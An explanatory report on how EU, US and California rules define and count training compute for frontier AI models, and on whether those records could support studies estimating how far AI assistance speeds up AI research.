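# Compute reporting rules for frontier AI models and their value as research data

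## What attribution studies measure and what data they need

Compute reporting rules are laws and regulations that require developers of the largest AI models to record, publish or report to a government certain facts about how they built those models. In AI, "compute" means both computation and the chips that perform it. The rules apply to frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Legislators wanted to identify these models before anyone had tested them, so they chose the amount of computation used in training as the criterion.

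The count is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model, as a given rule defines it. Research compute is broader and covers all the computation a developer uses for research and development in a period, including experiments, failed runs and models that are never released. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

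Such records might also help researchers explain why AI improves as fast as it does. An attribution study estimates how much of the observed progress in AI came from each of four causes, which are more compute, more staff, more money, and AI assistance. AI assistance means the work that AI systems do in AI research, such as writing code or running experiments.

### Why the share of AI assistance matters

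If AI assistance brings the next model sooner, and that model then gives more assistance, progress could keep accelerating. The field calls this recursive self-improvement. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports an estimate, based on interviews with AI researchers, that progress could become two to 20 times as fast. That would leave less time to deal with every other risk from AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that systems able to build their own successors might raise the risk of humans losing control over them. Outsiders have trouble judging how close any of this is. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the research happens inside the companies, where policymakers cannot easily see the rate of progress.

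The answer also matters for commitments companies have already made. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and the company disclosed in a stock-market filing that it might soon meet it, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. A company that doubled its pace would cross such a threshold if the gain came from using its own models, but not if it came from buying chips.

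METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 trying to answer the question for one company. Its benchmark analysis found that Anthropic's scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, not 80% of all progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Readers cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

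### A model of research effort

A simple model shows what such a study has to know:

E = C^a × (M × L)^(1−a)

E is research effort, C is research compute, L is research staff and M is the multiplier from AI assistance. Each is a ratio to its level in a starting year, so all four begin at 1. If M rises to 2, each researcher accomplishes what two would have accomplished with the AI help available in the starting year. The exponent *a*, between 0 and 1, is the weight of compute, so a 1% rise in C raises E by about *a*%.

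A company can count its chips and its staff, but nobody can count M. A study has to solve for it:

M = (1/L) × (E / C^a)^(1/(1−a))

M is therefore whatever the other inputs leave unexplained. Economists have long estimated technology's contribution to growth in the same way, as the part of output growth that capital and labour do not account for, known as the Solow residual. A residual also includes any other factor the model leaves out. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) applies this accounting to AI research and warns that its unobserved productivity term may capture factors beyond capital and labour. In the model above, a lucky breakthrough or a better-run laboratory would be counted as AI assistance.

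A hypothetical developer's rate of progress doubles over some period while its research staff grows 1.5-fold. If progress is proportional to research effort, so that E = 2, and a = 0.5, the formula reduces to M = E² / (C × L). If research compute tripled, M is 4 / 4.5, or 0.89, and no assistance effect appears, because more chips and more people would more than account for the speed-up. If research compute only doubled, M is 4 / 3, or 1.33, and each researcher has become a third more productive. M equals 1 when compute has grown 2.67-fold, so an outsider who knew only that compute had grown two- to threefold could not tell whether AI had helped.

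The choice of a matters as well, though less evenly:

| Growth in research compute | M if a = 1/3 | M if a = 1/2 | M if a = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Threefold | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.59 |

The value of a does not affect the result in the top row, where compute grows exactly as fast as progress, but in the bottom row it determines whether AI assistance appears as a modest help or a large hindrance. Errors in the measure of progress, E, affect the result even more, because the formula squares E when a is 0.5. Using METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for E in the hypothetical case with doubled compute gives an M anywhere from 0.75 to 2.61.

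The dispute over METR's finding was about this input. METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR reasoned that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replied that the relevant input was *research* compute. He uses a formula of the same form, with an exponent of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on research compute, and reasons that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to expand research compute to match. Counting that expansion cuts AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to under half.

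A fair reply to Tadepalli is that if the company bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, the chips are partly an effect of AI, and some of the growth credited to them should be credited to AI. Growth accounting cannot settle this because it divides growth among the inputs but does not explain why each input grew.

### What the model assumes

The formula is a Cobb–Douglas function, which sets the elasticity of substitution at 1 in advance. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, while at high values one can readily replace the other. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) points out this restriction when testing its own use of the function.

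It is not known whether an elasticity of 1 is right for AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, estimated the elasticity from company data in two ways. With research compute as the input, the estimate was 2.58, which would mean that labour could largely replace chips. With the number of near-frontier experiments as the input, it was −0.10, effectively zero, which would mean that extra AI labour achieves almost nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes a value between 0 and 1 for the tasks that make up research. A study that assumed a different value would calculate a different M from the same records.

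The model also assumes that AI assistance affects research only through staff productivity. In practice, a good AI assistant might save compute by choosing better experiments, but the formula would still count that saving as human productivity. The assistant also runs on chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference (running trained models to write code) grew 100-fold in six months. If C includes the chips that run the assistant, part of AI's contribution counts as compute and M comes out too low.

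The formula also rests on two assumptions about returns. The first is that doubling staff and compute together doubles research effort, which ignores work duplicated between teams. The second is that a given effort always yields the same rate of progress, but in industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research. If ideas in AI are also getting harder to find, researchers must become more productive just to keep the same pace, and the formula would not capture that increase.

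### How one study handles missing inputs

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine, most of them economists, ran into these gaps in September 2026. They ask whether AI's feedback into research is strong enough for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress speeds up even with no growth in staff or chips. Their measure of research effort has three inputs: human researchers (L), experimental compute (E in their notation) and the inference compute that runs AI researchers (K). Its growth rate is an average of the three growth rates, each weighted by that input's share of spending:

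g_R = S_L × g_L + S_E × g_E + S_K × g_K

The weights rest on a result from the theory of the firm. A company that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to what the input contributes at the margin, so an input's share of the budget equals its weight in production. By the same reasoning, *a* in the simpler model is compute's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went to researchers' salaries. Taken at face value, that would put *a* near two-thirds, in the last column of the table above.

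They had estimates of uneven quality for most terms in this equation. Total staff at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. Their table lists the inference share and its growth as "No data available", so they assumed that total research effort triples each year. They also take algorithmic efficiency to triple each year, meaning that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third. The return to research is therefore ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

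The authors measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate from past models that capability responds to algorithmic efficiency with an elasticity of 6.5. For the loop to sustain itself, the return to research, the gain in research effort per index point and 6.5 must multiply to more than 1. With a return to research of 1, each extra index point would have to raise research effort by at least 15%. For comparison, the authors use a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over the 16 points by which Claude Opus 4.8 beats a model of early 2025, that gain is about 9% a point. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be strengthening.

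This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that research effort tripled each year. By the same arithmetic, the threshold would be about 10%, barely above the 9% estimate, if effort had only doubled each year, and closer to 23% if it had grown fivefold. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. Naam, who is sceptical, uses his own model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* and finds that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, a far wider gap than the one between 9% and 15%. He too says that better data are needed.

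### The five data series

An attribution study needs five series, all for the same company and the same periods.

| Series | Its place in the model | What Cunningham and colleagues had to work with |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute | C | Estimates of how a few companies split their compute between experiments and final runs |
| Research staff | L | Growth in total headcount, with no reliable split between researchers and other employees |
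| Use of AI in research | A check on M, and AI's own draw on compute | Staff surveys and counts of code; nothing on inference spending |
| Spending | The weight a, and a second route to growth in effort | Research compute spending for several companies, but no series over time |
| A measure of progress | The rate of progress, from which a study infers E | Estimates of yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency that run from threefold to tenfold |

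A second way to measure growth in research effort is to subtract growth in input prices from growth in the research budget. This requires a price index that accounts for compute prices falling quickly while wages do not, and Cunningham and colleagues know of no existing index that fits.

Companies publish more data on AI use than on anything else on the list, so this series deserves some care. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart of daily AI spending for the median researcher, which climbs from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. The chart measures use but not benefit. Kwa (2026) tries to infer the benefit from use. He starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the code is as good and as concise as before, he derives a more than twofold gain in researchers' total output, though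 others at METR disagree with him.

Surveys provide weaker evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff, in informal polls, put their own speed-up at as much as 12 times. It says METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because faster individuals do not make a company faster by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing. Such figures are useful as a cross-check. If M from the formula rises while nobody's use of AI has changed, the residual includes some other factor.

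Measuring algorithmic progress requires figures for training compute, because a bigger training run yields a better model even without advances in research. Analysts therefore subtract the effect of training compute from capability scores and call the remainder algorithmic progress. M is in turn a residual of that progress, so an error in the training compute figure carries over to the estimate of AI assistance. Cunningham and colleagues say that such figures have been scarce for models since 2024. They also acknowledge that the subtraction is imperfect, because some algorithmic improvements help only in very large training runs.

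### Six tests of usable data

A record can contain one of these series and still be of no use to a study. Six properties decide the matter.

- **Coverage.** The record takes in all of a developer's research compute, including failed runs and unreleased models, and it exists for every developer that matters. METR's estimate for Anthropic falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies, as Lorica reports.
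- **Definition.** All developers count the same thing and state what they counted. Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers by changing what they meant by the compute input.
- **Precision.** The figures are fine enough to separate rival explanations. The worked case requires telling a doubling of compute from a tripling, and a notice that some model has passed a threshold cannot do that.
- **Frequency.** New figures arrive often enough to catch the change. An annual total would flatten the rise in OpenAI's spending per researcher, which took about seven months.
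- **Continuity over time.** The series keeps its definitions from year to year and reaches back to a period when AI gave little help. METR's baseline ran only from March 2024 to October 2025, and it acknowledges, according to Infobae, that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.
- **Access.** People able to carry out the study can see the figures and can publish enough for others to check the result. METR had the first half of this at Anthropic and largely lacked the second. McCandlish defended the redactions on the ground that the details would give other developers a roadmap for going faster.

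### Three regimes with other purposes

Nobody designed the three regimes for attribution studies. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industrial readiness, to have companies tell the federal government about powerful models relevant to national security. President Donald Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025. The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025. Those duties are meant to inform businesses that build on the models, support copyright enforcement, and let the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers, watch for systemic risks. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to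 show the public how they manage the risk of a catastrophe. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, had failed with an earlier bill, SB 1047, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*.

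## How the rules define and count training compute

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The 2023 US order and California's SB 53 set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Developers have to estimate training compute because no instrument in a data centre displays it, and they first have to know which computations to count. The rules differ on this, so the figure covers more of a developer's research compute under some rules than under others.

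Of the three regimes, only the EU's includes a method for estimating compute, set out in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Amendments to the AI Act that entered into force in July 2026 left the duties for general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The threshold may still change. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

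### Two ways to estimate the number

Providers may use any method that they judge accurate enough, and the annex describes two common ones. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

C is training compute, N is the number of chips, L is the time they were in use, in seconds, and H is their peak speed in FLOP per second. U is utilisation, the fraction of that peak that the chips reach on average. It is well below 1 because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other.

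Suppose a developer trains a model on 4,000 A100s and 2,000 H100s, two generations of Nvidia chip, for 100 days. That makes 4×10^5 A100-days and 2×10^5 H100-days. The Commission's own examples use peak speeds of 300 trillion FLOP per second for the A100 and 989 trillion for the H100. A day has 86,400 seconds, so at 40% utilisation the sum is:

A100s: 4×10^5 × 86,400 × 3.00×10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 4.1×10^24

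H100s: 2×10^5 × 86,400 × 9.89×10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 6.8×10^24

Total: ≈ 1.1×10^25 FLOP

This model is just above the EU threshold, but at 36% utilisation it would be just below, at 9.9×10^24. A developer can therefore know exactly how many chips it used and for how long, and still be unsure whether its model exceeds the threshold.

The other method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. D is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, making a prediction (the forward pass) takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters (the backward pass) takes about four more operations per parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 18 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^11 × 1.8 × 10^13 operations, or about 1.1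 × 10^25 FLOP, the same total as for the cluster above.

This shortcut works for dense models, in which every parameter helps process every token. Many large models activate only some of their parameters for each token, so using their full parameter count overestimates the compute. The shortcut also fits reinforcement learning poorly. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from their scores, and producing the attempts takes many forward passes with no backward pass.

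The hardware method works for reinforcement learning only if the developer uses the right utilisation for each stage. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training (the long initial run on a large body of text) and a lower range for reinforcement learning. A developer that applied its pre-training figure to both stages would overcount the operations its chips performed during reinforcement learning.

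Numerical precision causes another difficulty. The Commission tells providers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision, but chips perform more operations per second at lower precision. For the H800, a version of the H100, Denain and Wu use a peak speed of 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second at 16 bits and 1.513×10^15 at 8 bits. A developer that switched from 16 to 8 bits at the same utilisation would report about 50% more compute from the same chips in the same time. A researcher doing an attribution study would see this as growth in the compute input, when the developer had instead used its hardware more efficiently.

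### What the EU count includes and leaves out

The Commission uses two definitions. For an ordinary general-purpose model, training compute is the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For a model with systemic risk, and for finding out whether a model belongs in that class, the provider works out *cumulative* training compute. As a general rule this takes in everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. The annex gives examples on both sides of the line:

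| Kind of work | Counted | Need not be counted |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that updates the model's parameters | Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning |
| Synthetic data (data that a model generates) | Generating data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the developer discards | Generating data that is publicly accessible; failed experiments whose results the developer discards |
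| Earlier models | Training any model whose weights the developer merges into the new one or uses as its starting point | Training a parent model used in distillation |
| Research and testing | – | Exploratory research, evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) |
| Memory saving | – | Recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them |

Some of these distinctions are narrow. If a provider generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten. But if a whole data-generation experiment fails and the provider discards the results, it may count none of that compute.

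Whether an earlier model's training compute counts toward a new model's total depends on how the developer reuses that model. In distillation, a developer trains a new model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a parent model. The compute used to produce those outputs counts if they are private, but the compute used to train the parent does not. If the developer instead starts the new model from the parent's weights, all of the parent's training compute counts. Two companies could therefore use the same amount of compute to build a parent and a new model but report very different totals.

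The wording "need not be counted" also leaves some discretion. A cautious provider might include its evaluations or recomputation while a competitor leaves them out, and both would be following the guidelines. Recomputation alone can make a noticeable difference, since a training run that repeats the whole forward pass to save memory uses eight operations per parameter and token, while the formula counts six.

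For attribution studies, the most damaging exclusion is compute that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans". The Commission's examples are exploratory projects that lead to more efficient training techniques and failed experiments with synthetic data. The exclusion suits the Commission's purpose of predicting how capable, and so how risky, one model is, because an experiment that taught a researcher something did not itself make the model larger or train it for longer. But an attribution study is meant to explain how a company finds better methods, and compute contributes to that mainly through experiments. The C in the model of research effort above is therefore largely compute that the EU count leaves out.

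The phrase also causes a problem as AI systems do more of the research. Suppose an AI agent runs an experiment, draws the conclusion and changes the training code without any human learning from it. Read literally, the exemption does not cover that experiment, so its compute would count under the general rule. The compute that runs coding assistants might count for the same reason. A developer's EU figure could therefore rise when it automates its research, even if it uses no more chips, and its figures from before and after the change would not be comparable.

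Two more features make compute figures hard to compare over time. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run starts, including updates after release, as part of the same model's life. The cumulative count can therefore grow for years, and a researcher who wanted an annual figure would need to know how much compute was used in each year. The definition of training compute also widens at 10^25 FLOP, so if one model falls below that threshold and its successor rises above it, part of the apparent growth may come from the wider definition.

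### The two American definitions

The US and California texts each define the count in a sentence or two. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that ran the federal AI reporting, published its proposed rule in the Federal Register in September 2024, four months before President Trump rescinded the order it was based on. The rule would have applied to anyone who conducted "any AI model training run" with more than 10^26 operations, and separately to owners of large computing clusters. BIS defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and gave pre-training and fine-tuning as examples.

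That definition leaves unclear whether pre-training and a later round of reinforcement learning are one run or two. If they are two, a developer could split 1.8×10^26 operations evenly between the stages and stay below the threshold. Generating synthetic data appears to fall outside the count because it is not a process by which a model learns. BIS did specify that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, although chips often perform them as one step. The factor of 6 in the EU formula also counts them as two. A developer that counted the pair as one operation would report half as much compute.

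*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, which removes the ambiguity about which stages count. The bill does not mention synthetic data, distillation or merged weights, and it gives no estimation method or margin of error. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition, considering, among other things, whether people other than the developer could verify that a model meets it.

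### One developer's year under three definitions

A hypothetical developer illustrates how much the definitions differ. In one year it uses 10.7×10^26 FLOP of research compute. It trains a large parent model that it never releases, distils it into a smaller model, improves the smaller model with reinforcement learning and private synthetic data, and releases the result. It also runs many small experiments, each using far less than 10^26 operations.

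| Work done in the year | Compute (10^26 FLOP) | EU cumulative count | US proposed rule | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 2.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.0 | Yes | Only if part of the same run | Yes |
| Private synthetic data | 0.5 | Yes | Apparently not | Not mentioned |
| Experiments | 4.0 | No | No | No |
| Evaluations | 0.2 | No | No | No |
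| Unreleased parent model | 3.0 | No | As a separate run | As a separate model |
| **Count for the released model** | **10.7 in total** | **3.5** | **2.0 or 3.0** | **3.0** |

The EU count for the released model is 3.5 out of 10.7, about a third of the year's research compute. California's count is 3.0, or 28%, if synthetic data does not count. Under the US proposal, the count is 2.0 or 3.0, depending on how one reads "training run".

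The American texts cover the parent model better than the AI Act does. The parent passes 10^26 operations on its own, so it would have triggered the federal rule, and it makes its owner a frontier developer in California even though nobody outside the company can use it. With the parent included, the California definition covers 6.0 out of 10.7. The AI Act's duties apply to models that a provider places on the market, so an unreleased parent has no EU figure of its own. However, both American counts are used only to decide whom the rules cover, and a developer can know that it has passed 10^26 operations without telling anyone by how much.

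None of the definitions covers the experiments, which are the largest item in the table.

An incomplete count could still be useful. The formula for the effect of AI assistance requires *growth* in research compute, and a figure that always covered a third of the total would grow at the same rate as the total. The count becomes misleading when the covered share changes. If the developer doubled its experiments to 8.0 the next year and changed nothing else, its research compute would rise by 37%, to 14.7, but its EU count would stay at 3.5. With *a* at one half, a researcher who relied on the EU count would overestimate M, the multiplier from AI assistance, by the same 37%.

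The share can also change for technical reasons. If the developer had started the released model from the parent's weights instead of distilling it, the same compute would have produced an EU count of 6.5, nearly twice as high.

### Evidence from real companies

The best available evidence suggests the share covered is small and varies. The estimate that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 comes from press reports of documents the company showed investors. According to the reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion that year on training compute, $1.8 billion on running models for customers, and $1 billion on research compute "amortized" over several years. Epoch AI assumed the research compute was amortized over two years, which raises that figure to $2 billion and brings the total for research and development to $5 billion. It combined training and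 research because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them. The documents date from September 2024, so the fourth-quarter figures were projections.

Epoch AI then estimated the cost of training the models that OpenAI released or announced between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. For the largest, GPT-4.5, it used satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona and third-party reports. It estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends together gives about $130 million, and the high ends about $1.2 billion. The true cost is unlikely to be at either extreme, but outsiders have to guess this widely when the developer publishes none of the three inputs. Including its estimates for the other models, Epoch AI put the total cost of final runs at roughly $500 million.

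Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, repeated the exercise for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Company | R&D compute spending over about a year | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

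MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, whose cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. They suggest that a company behind the frontier needs fewer experiments because it can learn from others what works. MiniMax fits this explanation but Z.ai does not. With only three companies to compare, they draw no firm conclusion.

The EU count would cover a somewhat higher share than these percentages, because the Commission includes the generation of synthetic data when the data are private, while Denain and Wu place it outside the final run. The percentages also measure spending rather than operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail or researchers stop to look at results, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training. If experiments ran at half the utilisation of final runs,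 OpenAI's 9.6% of spending would be about 17.5% of operations, still well below the third in the hypothetical case.

The share of training compute used for post-training, the stage after pre-training that includes reinforcement learning, also changes over time. Until 2024, most language models received about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. New techniques for training models to reason then made extra post-training so effective that a developer could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that, as a result, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, the first such drop in the GPT series.

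In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now spend $20 million on pre-training and still spend $2 million on post-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose not to because this would have required more experiments, data and time than it could spare while competitors were catching up.

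OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, while training compute per flagship model fell. Researchers using training compute as their input measure would have seen a better model produced with less compute and attributed the improvement to something else, perhaps AI assistance, even though much of it came from experiments that the EU's definition leaves out.

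Spending is an imperfect substitute for compute because newer chips deliver more computation per dollar. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total capacity grew from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. Research and development took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 and, going by the spending figures above, about three-quarters in 2024. These numbers imply that research compute tripled, while spending rose 1.8-fold. The comparison is rough because year-end capacity is not the same as use over a year. For the hypothetical company whose progress doubled while its staff grew 1.5-fold, M would be 1.48 if compute rose 1.8-fold and about 0.9 if it rose threefold, so the choice between two reasonable measures of compute determines whether AI assistance appears to have helped at all.

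### What a 30% margin does to growth rates

The Commission accepts an estimate of training compute if the provider judges it accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The margin is wide partly because providers must make the estimate before they start the large pre-training run, so the reported figure may be a forecast. Providers report it to two significant figures, such as 2.3×10^25 FLOP. This rounding introduces an error of at most 5%, so the figure looks more exact than the rules require it to be.

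A 30% margin matters little for judging whether a model is near a threshold, but much more for estimating a growth rate, which compares two uncertain numbers. Suppose a developer reports 1.0×10^26 FLOP for one model and 3.0×10^26 for the next. The true values could be 0.7–1.3×10^26 for the first and 2.1–3.9×10^26 for the second. If the errors run in opposite directions, the true increase could be as small as 1.6-fold (2.1 / 1.3) or as large as 5.6-fold (3.9 / 0.7). If the same hypothetical company's research compute figures carried this margin, M could be anywhere from 0.48 to 1.65.

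Those are the extremes. If the two errors are independent and every value within the margin is equally likely, the true growth would lie between about 2.3-fold and 3.9-fold roughly two-thirds of the time. Even within that narrower range, M could be above or below 1.

If a developer always overestimates its utilisation by a fifth, every figure it reports is a fifth too high, and the error cancels when a researcher divides one year's figure by another's. The error cancels only if the developer keeps using the same method. The Commission lets providers choose their method and does not require them to keep it, so a company could estimate one model's training compute from its chips and the next model's from its parameters. Providers do have to describe their approach when they notify the Commission, and an analyst who could read those descriptions would at least know when a company changed its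 method. The errors do not cancel in comparisons between companies, because each company has its own bias.

The problem is smaller over longer periods, because only the errors in the first and last figures affect the average growth rate. If a developer's reported compute triples every year for four years, the true average growth could be as low as 2.6-fold or as high as 3.5-fold a year. But the acceleration that METR examined at Anthropic had lasted about a year.

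## What the EU AI Act requires providers to record

The AI Act requires providers to record their estimates of training compute in two documents. The first is a notice that the provider must send to the Commission when a model has reached, or will reach, 10^25 FLOP. The second is a far more detailed technical file that the provider must write and keep for every general-purpose model it puts on the EU market, and that the Commission sees only on request.

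### The notice

Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Because providers estimate compute before the main training run, a company that decides in January on a run of 3×10^25 FLOP must report it within two weeks, even if training starts in spring.

The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. A compute figure estimated in advance would be too low if the run lasted longer than planned or the provider added a round of reinforcement learning, and Article 52 itself does not require the provider to send a corrected figure.

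A provider may argue in its notice that the model, despite its size, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the systemic-risk class. The Commission can also add a model to that class on its own initiative, using criteria other than compute, or after an alert from the AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

### The file

*Article 53*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to keep a file on how they trained and tested the model and on the results of its evaluation. *Annex XI* lists the minimum contents, including the computing resources used for training, the training time, the energy consumed and the amount of data. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, reproduces the annex online.

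Providers of models with systemic risk must also describe in detail their evaluations, their adversarial testing and how the parts of the system fit together. The evaluation results could be useful in an attribution study because the same file contains the training compute, which is needed to estimate algorithmic progress.

Providers may follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani) includes a Model Documentation Form that gathers the required items in one place. Signatories do not have to use the form, but they must have all the information it covers on record when they release a model. They must also update this information after relevant changes and keep the old versions for ten years after the model's release.

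### What the form contains

The form specifies who may receive each item and how exact the item must be. The recipients are the AI Office, the national authorities that supervise AI systems in each member state, and downstream providers, which are companies that build products on the model. These are the items most useful for research:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
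|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | FLOP, to at least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training time | Calendar days, and chip-days for each type of chip, to at least one significant figure | One of four ranges, from under a month to over six months | Nothing |
| Training energy | Megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures | Same | Nothing |
| Compute for a sample task after training | FLOP, to at least two significant figures | Same | Nothing |
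| Parameters | At least two significant figures | One of eight ranges, the highest being over 1 trillion | Same range |
| Amount of data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | Nothing |
| Methods of estimating compute and energy | Description | Same | Nothing |
| Training stages and reasons for design choices | Description | Same | Nothing |
| Earlier released models that the provider modified | Names and versions | Same | Same |

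The public has no right to any of these items, although the Code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of them.

An official with the complete form could check the entries against each other. The form's example of chip time is 4×10^5 A100-days and 2×10^5 H100-days. The cluster in the worked case above had the same chip time, which came to about 1.1×10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The form's example of a compute figure is 2.4×10^25 FLOP. These examples only illustrate the format, but if a provider entered both for one model, its chips would have had to run at 87% of peak speed, or 73% if the true number of chip-days were as high as rounding allows. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pre-training, so the official would have good reason to query the entry.

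The number of parameters (P) and the amount of training data (D) allow another check on the reported training compute (C), using the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D. This works only for dense models, because the form has a field for total parameters but none for the number active for each token. For a model that has 1 trillion parameters and activates 50 billion of them for each token, the formula would give a figure 20 times too high.

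Chip-days also help researchers account for changes in numerical precision. When a developer moves from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, its FLOP figure rises but its chip-days stay the same, so a researcher with both figures could tell that the developer had used its hardware differently rather than bought more.

National authorities may learn more from the energy figure than from the compute figure. If one model takes 1×10^25 FLOP and the next takes 3×10^25, the authorities may see 10^25 for both. But if training energy rises from 10,000 to 25,000 megawatt-hours, they see both numbers and can calculate the 2.5-fold increase. Energy is an imperfect guide to compute because newer chips do more work per unit of electricity. A provider may also enter "N/A" for energy if its cloud company does not supply the information needed for an estimate.

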